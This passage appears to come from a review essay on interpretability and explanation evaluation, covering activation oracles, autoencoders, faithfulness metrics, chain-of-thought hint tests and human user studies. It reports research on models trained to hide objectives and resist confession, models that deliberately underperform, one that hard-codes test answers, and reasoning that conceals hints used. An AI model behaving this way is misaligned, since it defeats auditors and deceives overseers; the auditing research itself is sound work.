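Reading these graphs takes training and time, so researchers have begun to train language models to do the reading. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. On auditing benchmarks, these models matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods.

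However, the answers of activation oracles are hard to rely on. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle may also fail to mention a concept that is present in the activations, so an omission is weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) investigates this problem. A question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" also suggests an answer, which the oracle can give without reading the activations.

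Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations without using leading questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reconstruct h. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small error ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the reconstruction, and trains the reconstructor to reduce the same error. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder's, with a few paragraphs of English in place of the list of features.

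In one of the team's examples, Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and ends the second line with "rabbit". Circuit tracing had already shown that Haiku activates features for "rabbit" at the line break, before it writes the second line. Fraser-Taliente's team gave the verbaliser Opus's activation at the line break, and the verbaliser's description repeatedly mentioned rabbits. The team edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the team added the difference between them to the original activation. Opus then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

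Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the edit may just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A hidden instruction told Opus that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the descriptions of its activations. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and applied the resulting difference to the activations, Opus gave odd numbers more often, even though the edited text contained no numbers. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

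The reconstructions account for 60–80% of the variance in the activations, so 20–40% is missing from the text. The text also contains errors, such as when it describes the carrot couplet and quotes lines that aren't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that claims which recur at several neighbouring tokens are more often true. They could establish this only for claims about the prompt, which can be checked by reading it. There is no such check for claims about what the model is planning or suspects, and nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence.

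The training objective doesn't require readable English either. The descriptions are readable because both copies are first trained on summaries written by another Claude model. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. In the finished versions, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely harmed the reconstruction, so they seem unlikely to contain a hidden code. The computation required is a bigger obstacle for agents, because describing each activation takes about 500 tokens. This makes it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

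### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

SAEs attracted more effort than the other tools. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 31% of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024 concerned concept-based explanations, the category that includes SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team was a major contributor to SAE research, and one of its main goals was to scale SAEs to larger models.

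In 2025 the same team published results that made it change course. On the harmful-intent task, probes restricted to a few SAE features coped worse with unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe. Smith and colleagues had expected them to cope better, because they would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it well but did distinctly worse on the new prompts, where the ordinary probe was almost perfect. Retraining the SAEs on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Part of the gap arose because SAEs discard relevant information. A linear probe that received ĥ instead of h lost about 0.001 in performance on the training prompts and 0.048 on the new ones.

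Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results across many datasets. Comparing the two methods on classification may favour probes, because they are trained on labelled examples, while SAEs are meant for finding things nobody thought to label. The DeepMind team did find SAEs useful for this, since an SAE feature revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. But Kantamneni and colleagues also used simpler methods to find such flaws in datasets. Smith and colleagues stopped prioritising basic SAE research but kept SAEs as one tool among others.

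At the end of 2025 the team generalised this into a research strategy and gave up the goal of fully reverse-engineering models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes measuring progress on concrete tasks related to safety. It recommends that researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the chain of thought, and develop new ones only when those fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model can detect that it is being tested, in which adding a vector to the activations worked better than more complex methods.

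Some researchers think this gives up too much. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will prove useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by predicting its uses. This is a fair argument for funding some ambitious research, but not for choosing SAEs in particular. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more specifically that if every method has to beat black-box baselines on a task, researchers will keep the methods that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. It also criticizes natural language autoencoders because they can invent what they describe and nobody can trace a description to its source.

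Results from 2026 partly support that complaint, but they are worse for SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they knew which features the SAEs should recover. Three of the four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of them, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but the experiment shows that a good reconstruction does not prove that the features are correct. The same caution applies to natural language autoencoders, whose makers also report explained variance.

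The two methods differ in usefulness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents various tools and asked them to find out why a model with a planted hidden goal misbehaved. The agents succeeded more often with natural language autoencoders, even without access to the model's training data, whereas SAEs did not reliably help in any set-up. The team still used SAE features to check what the verbaliser wrote, because an SAE applies a simple, fixed formula to the activations, which leaves less room for invention. Kantamneni's team, reflecting on its negative results in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, also leaves open the possibility that some future form of SAE will do better.

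## How is it tested whether an explanation matches the model?

Researchers change the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies, or they plant a known behaviour in a model and see whether anyone can find it. They use these tests because nobody has a list of a large model's true reasons to compare the explanation with. Both approaches expose bad explanations, but the scores depend heavily on the details of the test.

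### Plausible explanations can fail

Researchers test explanations most often for faithfulness, which 56% of the papers surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues claimed to evaluate. Explanations need other qualities too. Completeness is how much of the relevant computation or evidence an explanation covers, which is broader than requiring attributions to sum to the output. An explanation is stable if it changes little between almost identical inputs, and sparse if it names only a few things.

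An explanation can fail all four criteria and still sound right. Suppose a bank's credit model relies mainly on postcodes, and the bank has a language model write the refusal letters. One letter lists nine sensible reasons, from a short credit history to a recent change of job. It is unfaithful because the credit model did not use most of these facts, incomplete because it leaves out the postcode, and not sparse because it gives so many reasons. If an applicant with one pound more income gets nine different reasons, the explanations are also unstable. Either letter would still satisfy most readers, because they can compare it only with their own idea of why banks refuse people, not with the model.

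A faithful explanation isn't necessarily useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a map that correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram. The map is of little help if the radiologist has already found the lesion and the map reveals nothing about risk factors or the diagnosis.

### Removing the important parts

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and an explanation marks three words as important. If the tester deletes those words and the probability falls to 0.35, the explanation's comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. If the tester keeps only those words and the probability is 0.80, the sufficiency gap is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, which means the prediction depended on the marked words, and a small sufficiency gap, which means those words alone were almost enough to produce it.

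Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Take the review "Enjoyable, and not boring", again with a probability of 0.90, and suppose an explanation may mark only one word:

| Marked word | Without the word | Comprehensiveness | Word alone | Sufficiency gap |
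|---|---|---|---|---|
| enjoyable | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| not | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Deleting "not" turns the review into "Enjoyable, and boring", but "not" by itself gives the classifier almost no information. Marking "not" therefore scores better on comprehensiveness, while marking "enjoyable" scores better on sufficiency.

A measure called infidelity uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. If an attribution gives a word 0.20 but deleting the word lowers the probability by 0.50, the error is (0.20 − 0.50)² = 0.09. The tester averages such errors over many alterations. Shanklin and colleagues show that infidelity can also contradict each of the other two measures. Some researchers just check whether the attributions sum to the right total. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods designed to add up, such as SHAP, pass this test trivially.

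Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are to be expected, because the word "faithful" does not specify what an explanation claims about the model. Someone who marks "enjoyable" may mean that the word was enough for a positive verdict, or that the verdict depended on it. The tester should choose the measure that fits the claim. A sufficiency test suits what ISO/IEC call a justification, which only has to be enough to choose the decision. A refusal letter presented as giving the cause of the decision needs a test closer to comprehensiveness.

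### Unnatural inputs

A review with its key words cut out may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The fall from 0.90 to 0.35 could therefore be due as much to the damage to the text as to the loss of those particular words. With photographs, the tester must also choose what replaces the removed pixels, such as black, random noise or a patch generated by another program. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on this choice.

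Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR in 2019. The tester uses an attribution method to rank the pixels in every image in the dataset, removes the highest-ranked ones, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on images with gaps, the gaps are not unfamiliar input, and a large loss of accuracy suggests that the removed pixels carried useful information.

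The test requires a separate training run for every attribution method and every share of pixels removed, which is infeasible for a large language model. It also examines the retrained model instead of the one that needed explaining. If a credit model relies on postcodes and the tester removes them, the retrained model may learn the same pattern from local house prices. Its accuracy then barely falls, and the tester wrongly concludes that the postcode was unimportant.

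Madsen and colleagues propose doing the extra training in advance. They define an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated set of changes within a stated tolerance, and only if the model's training covered changes of that kind. This approach makes removal tests fairer for models built for the purpose, such as their Steerling-8B, but it doesn't help with the many models whose developers did no such training.

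### Random weights and rival methods

Adebayo and colleagues published a simpler check in 2018, which Moshkovitz and colleagues still cite as an example of an experiment that could have refuted its hypothesis. The tester replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers and computes the attribution map again. The randomized network has learned nothing about huskies, so if the map for "husky" looks the same as before, it cannot be showing what the trained network learned and may only be tracing outlines in the photograph. Passing this check is only weak evidence that a map is right, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

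By 2022 there were so many attribution methods that Krishna and colleagues studied how they disagree. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite this work in describing methods that contradict one another and leave researchers unsure which to adopt. A disagreement doesn't prove that either method is faulty. Even SHAP alone can give different results when the reference group changes, as in the credit example earlier, and each result correctly divides a different total. But when explanations contradict one another, an organisation can pick the most convenient one.

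Newer tests have not shown any one method to be clearly best. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attribution scores for 116 sparse-autoencoder features with the effects of altering those features inside a language model. For a linear classifier built on the features, SHAP's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the features' importance but no detectable correlation with the direction of the effects. The classifier's own weights, which require no attribution method, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction.

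### The hint test for chains of thought

A chain of thought has no scores to check, so researchers use a test that works like this:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. If the answer changes to A, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
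4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of changed answers for which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. If 200 answers change and 50 of their chains acknowledge the hint, the rate is 25%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had that rate in the best-known version of the test, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer key hidden in the question's metadata and a claim of unauthorised access to the answer. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with open weights, scored 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that the unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so length does not indicate faithfulness. It also recounts that when training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

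Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. The overall faithfulness rate was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints about unauthorised access that had swayed them, but only 35.5% of the hints that they had given a certain answer before.

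DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version of the test, almost double its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader criterion for what counts as acknowledging a hint could explain the difference. The criterion alone can change the result a lot. When Young first searched the chains for phrases such as "professor said" and passed only the unmatched ones to a panel of language models, 97.3% of the chains influenced by the professor hint counted as faithful. When a judge model had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, the figure was 53.9%. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young concludes that the test does not measure an objective property of a model. That may be too strong, since some differences between models are large under any judge, but a single percentage means very little unless the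 judge and hints are reported with it.

Young also used a rough keyword count to compare the chains of thought with the final answers. About 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the chains and 0% of the answers mentioned it. People who see only the answer therefore get a much less faithful explanation than people who can read the reasoning.

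#### Newer models

Anthropic had stopped relying on the hint test because, according to its safety reports, its newer models hardly followed hints any more. Redwood Research checked this on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that all of them still followed some wrong hints (*hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*). The GPT-5.6 models were among the most easily swayed and rarely mentioned the hints they had followed. However, outsiders see only a summary of the newest commercial models' reasoning, so the original reasoning may have mentioned a hint that the summary left out.

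All 30 models were more faithful about wrong hints than about correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap was an artefact, because models sometimes got a question right on a second try without any help, and the test attributed the correct answer to the hint. After the Redwood project removed such questions, the median gap was 19 points.

Agents get much of their information from files and web pages, and a test that puts a hint in the user's message doesn't reproduce this. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, together with clues to the user's politics. The clues came either in the user's message or from a tool, as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. When an answer followed the user's preference,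 the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning stated the decision to follow it, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the clue, and counted how often it did.

On every model, the rate was 8 to 77 percentage points lower when the clue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. It was also lower for raw material than for summaries. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source did not reliably help. The instruction narrowed the difference between the user's message and the tool on seven models and widened it on four. This difference was measured in the share of all cases where the answer followed the preference with no acknowledgement of this in the reasoning.

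#### Unfaithful or just incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model does many computations in parallel, so any short verbal account must omit some. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. A 25% rate therefore does not prove that three quarters of all reasoning is false. But a hint that changed the answer is an important omission, just as a refusal letter that left out the one fact that decided the case would be a bad explanation even if the rest of it were true.

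The difficulty of the hint also matters. In *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, the 11 models tested often followed simple hints without acknowledging them, but almost never did so when the hints required a calculation. Chains of thought may therefore be more informative when a model has to work something out than when it can copy an answer, so results from simple hints don't carry over to long calculations.

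Another test alters the reasoning itself. In work that Young describes, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the final answer changed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied widely from task to task. Unlike the hint test, this test can detect reasoning that doesn't affect the answer, but it doesn't show what that reasoning left out.

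### Planting a behaviour and looking for it

Researchers can also judge explanation tools by whether they help people discover something true about a model. To test this, they use extra training to give a model a hidden property that they already know about. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, giving answers that the reward models used in training would score highly, and also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model. Sparse autoencoders were among the techniques available, and three of the teams found the objective.

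This showed that an audit could succeed, but four teams are too few to compare tools, and nobody can repeat an audit after learning the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor instead. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or praising everything that Anthropic's researchers propose. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses about the behaviour and succeeded if any of them was correct.

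| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many prompts for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many forced openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. In each, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts, because the agent used the same techniques poorly when it had to write its own. Forcing a model to write the user's next message works because the model tends to reproduce its training data. For example, a model with the bias towards Anthropic wrote messages from users who claimed to work there, which allowed the agent to identify the bias.

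Tools that read or alter activations helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the model had learned the planted behaviour from documents describing it and had been trained only mildly against confessing. With stronger training against confession, the agent did 3 to 4 points worse with these tools than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders had one clear success, helping the agent find a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, against 1 of 16 without them. With forced openings, the agent found it in 15 of 16 attempts.

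One reason for the poor results is that the agent still has to interpret the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. The autoencoder revealed features about competitive programming in this model, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor, and a more capable one might learn more from the same evidence. Interpretability tools have done better elsewhere. For example, natural language autoencoders helped agents find a planted goal. And in a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

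### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Extra training on one narrow subject leaves traces in a model's activations even when the conversation is about something else. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) investigated how much the training method affects how easily a trained-in quirk can be detected. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles and three other techniques were still far better at detecting the quirk in some versions than in others. Mixing the quirk into a model's original training, which is closer to how unwanted behaviours arise, often made it harder to detect. Having one model learn the quirk from another's answers usually made it much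 harder to detect.

Some test models are flawed in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes two models that both showed the same planted behaviour 71% of the time, but one could no longer hold an ordinary conversation without repeating itself. The paper also reports that such quality problems predict how well a tool will recover the behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) required each of 13 AuditBench models to show its behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. These conditions were set in advance, and only seven models met both. The paper's own technique, which retrains a limited number of a model's parameters, worked on all seven, but this result excludes the models where the behaviour was weakest.

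Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour that arose in ordinary conversations, rather than planting it, and found its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short program that picks a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the team renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the misreading.

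The team collected many such experiments and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The agent saw the conversation, and in some runs it could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. None of the three improved its predictions. The result held when the team used agents from other companies and spent a night optimising the prompts. Several team members had helped develop these tools, so the team is unlikely to have used them badly.

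The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions contained an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. An auditor can often find a planted behaviour by spotting a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation. In Gemma's case, "max" and "min" were easy to see, but it was hard to know that they mattered.

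The experiment covered only behaviours that someone can explain by editing a prompt. The agent could read activations but not change them, so it could not use methods such as steering. Developers most want interpretability tools for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested but does not say so in its output. These questions have no known answers to check the tools against, and the tools' failure on easier questions is a reason to trust them less on these.

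## Do explanations help people judge and decide?

Explanations often don't improve people's judgments or decisions. In many experiments, they made people follow a model more often, including when it was wrong, so their decisions were no more accurate. Explanations help most clearly in tasks where people can use them to check the answer. Most researchers who develop explanation methods don't seem to test them on people.

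### What user studies measure

Suppose a bank adds explanations to its credit model. It could measure satisfaction by asking its loan officers whether they find the explanations helpful, and understanding of the model by asking them to predict its output for a new application. It could also count how many of their decisions are right, or measure reliance, which is how often they follow the model. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue that the goal is the right amount of trust, so that people neither overlook the system's errors nor ignore its correct advice. Good explanations would therefore increase reliance when the model is right and reduce it when the model is wrong.

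These measures can give different results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people found a language model's written account of SHAP values more convincing than the values alone in 93% of cases. The written accounts also greatly improved people's understanding of the model being explained, but did not change how often they agreed with it.

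Reliance can also rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose the credit model is right about 80 of 100 applications, and an officer has to approve or refuse each one:

| | Follows the model when it is right | Follows it when it is wrong | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 64 + 12 = 76 |
| With explanation | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 72 + 4 = 76 |

The officer follows the model 88 times instead of 72 but makes no more right decisions. The model alone would have made 80 right decisions. When a person and a model together do better than either alone, researchers call it complementary performance.

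Measuring reliance separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong can still be unfair to the person using it. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2023) imagine two identical loan applications for which a model gives the same advice. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, a loan officer who followed the advice both times is counted as relying on it rightly once and wrongly once, although nobody could have told the cases apart. They prefer to judge reliance by whether the officer follows the model when it is more likely than the officer to be right.

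### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US centre for defence research, reports that only 126 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI (0.7%) validated their methods with people. The paper behind this figure, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), gives 128, which also rounds to 0.7%. The team had expected 30–40%. It proceeded as follows:

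1. It searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of academic literature, for terms such as "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning". Leaving out reviews, workshop papers and papers in other languages than English, it found 18,254 papers.
2. It kept the 253 papers whose title or abstract also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation", "human experiment" or "end-user feedback".
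3. Three people scored each of these papers. They excluded 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the other 237 had tested their method on people.

The share is therefore 54% of the 237 on-topic papers, or 0.7% of all the papers from the first search. The second figure is correct only if none of the 18,001 papers the team didn't read included a test on people. That is unlikely, because the narrow list of phrases leaves out "user study" and "participants". For example, the search would miss a skin-diagnosis study with 776 participants, described below, because its abstract mentions explainable AI but contains none of the required phrases.

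An earlier review by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, covered 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five evaluated explanations with users. That figure is hard to compare with Suh and colleagues' 0.7%, which is a share of all papers that mention explainable AI, including those that use it for scientific discovery. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their search missed nine out of ten human tests, the share would be only 7%. Human tests are clearly uncommon, but 0.7% is best read as a minimum.

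Some of the tests the team found were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many just asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or which of two explanations was more explainable when one was obviously bad.

### Can the reader check the answer?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the model's answer. Suppose a model's answer is that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit, and its explanation is a drawing of the route. Anyone can check the answer in seconds by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall. Without the drawing, a person has to trust the model or solve the maze.

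The check can confirm that a maze has a route but can't rule one out, because a line that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no other route exists. It is also little help when the question is which of three exits is nearest, because a person who sees only a route to the model's chosen exit can't tell whether another might be nearer. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each of the three.

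Even a poor model can be useful when people can check its answers. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person working alone classifies 80% of images correctly and the model 10%, but the person can always tell from the explanation whether the model is right. The person accepts the model's answer in that 10% of cases and classifies the rest alone, so together they get 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% right.

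A medical risk score is different. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of a heart attack within ten years at 30%, and an explanation attributes most of this to smoking and high blood pressure. The doctor can confirm both factors, but this doesn't show whether the risk is 30% or 15%. Waiting ten years wouldn't show it either, because the patient could have a heart attack or avoid one at either level of risk. A hospital could check the score by counting heart attacks among thousands of patients who received it, but it wouldn't need explanations for that.

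An explanation can still expose a bad mistake, for instance by showing that a model diagnosed lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this seldom helps, because models often make mistakes for plausible reasons. A model can also be right for a bad reason, and a doctor who notices the bad reason still has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

Their argument implies that faithfulness, the subject of the previous section, matters less for a single decision. A valid route through the maze proves that a route exists, even if the model reached its answer in some other way. The argument doesn't cover debugging or auditing a model, where faithful explanations may still be valuable.

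As evidence, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together outperformed either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they did so even without the explanations. Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, when the results were already public, which weakens this evidence.

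*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) provides more direct evidence, because its experiments varied how much effort checking took. In five studies with 731 participants, people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. How often they accepted wrong answers depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it, so an explanation may not help if they have no reason to check it, even when they could.

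### Experiments with language models

Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any prediction, including ones the reader cannot check. Marusich and colleagues tested such explanations on 320 people recruited online. Each person made 20 judgements, either about whether a student would pass a course or whether somebody earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

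The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy. People followed the model more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction, and much of the increase seemed to come from cases where the model was wrong. The team had registered its tests of accuracy and overall reliance in advance, but not its analysis of reliance when the model was wrong, so that finding is weaker evidence.

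Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found a similar effect in a task where mistakes could be dangerous. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas, a kind of skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. Participants judged each photograph with and without AI advice. The advice changed their accuracy by the following numbers of percentage points:

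| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction and a language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The AI was right about 10 of the 12 photographs, so people gained more on average with explanations (7.7 points) than without (4.8). If the AI had been right only half the time, and its right and wrong answers had each had the same effect as before, people would have lost 3.9 points with explanations and 3.0 without. Whether such explanations help on average therefore depends on the AI's accuracy, which a patient using an app at home is unlikely to know.

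Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph. Wrong advice hardly affected the doctors' accuracy, but their accuracy without AI was only 11.5%, which left little room for it to fall. Expertise may also have protected them, since medical students on the same task relied more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. Explanations by a language model didn't make the doctors more accurate than the prediction alone. Accuracy rose by 17.7 points with the explanations and by 25.8 points without them, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better with the explanations.

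Explanations had a more positive effect in a radiology study. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI, and the others received advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short comments, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

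Part of the 7.2 points may come from better diagnoses rather than better explanations, because GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and about 15 when it did not. The advantage remained when the team adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. It was no longer statistically significant when the team looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three forms of advice or wrong in all three, though this removed the cases where the form mattered most.

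The reasoning did not help radiologists catch more mistakes than a bare diagnosis did. They accepted about 30% of wrong diagnoses that came with reasoning, and 25–31% of those that came with little or no explanation. With the list of five, they accepted the top suggestion in 63–80% of the cases where it was wrong. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so there was no complementary performance. The groups rated the advice about equally helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the differences between the formats.

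Written explanations also failed to improve decisions in a field experiment with real competition entries. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 proposals. Evaluators who received AI recommendations did better than those who worked alone, but adding written reasons only made them follow the recommendations more. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in a newer version of the study, the reasons led evaluators to reject more proposals that an expert panel wanted to advance.

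### Avoiding explanations

People may want an explanation for reasons other than accuracy. A lender's model might predict defaults well but still penalise borrowers for their race, and an explanation could reveal this to the loan officer. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) investigated whether people want this information.

In a study described in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), Chan recruited 2,512 people online to act as loan officers, deciding on real $10,000 loans to unemployed borrowers. In each pair of borrowers, an AI estimated one's risk of default at under 10% and the other's at over 90%, and participants could follow its recommendation or approve both loans. Some participants earned a larger bonus if the loan was repaid, while others' pay did not depend on repayment.

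In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants with a stake in repayment were more eager than the others to see the scores, but about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation when they knew it might involve race and gender. This gap almost vanished when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, which suggests that these participants were avoiding evidence of unfairness rather than extra reading. Still, more than half of all participants skipped the explanation, so the 10-point gap leaves most of the skipping unexplained.

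When explanations showed that the AI had penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation.

In a second experiment, Chan removed the conflict between profit and fairness. An AI had rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had not worked for two years, and participants said how much they would pay to find out whether this was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if the employment gap was the reason for the rating, participants could now tell that the rating was too pessimistic. An explanation can help in this way even when nobody can verify the prediction, because the person has information that the model lacks. But the amount participants were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. It rose,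 by 23.7%, only when Chan explained how to combine the two pieces of information.

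## How can a model's behaviour or answers be proved correct?

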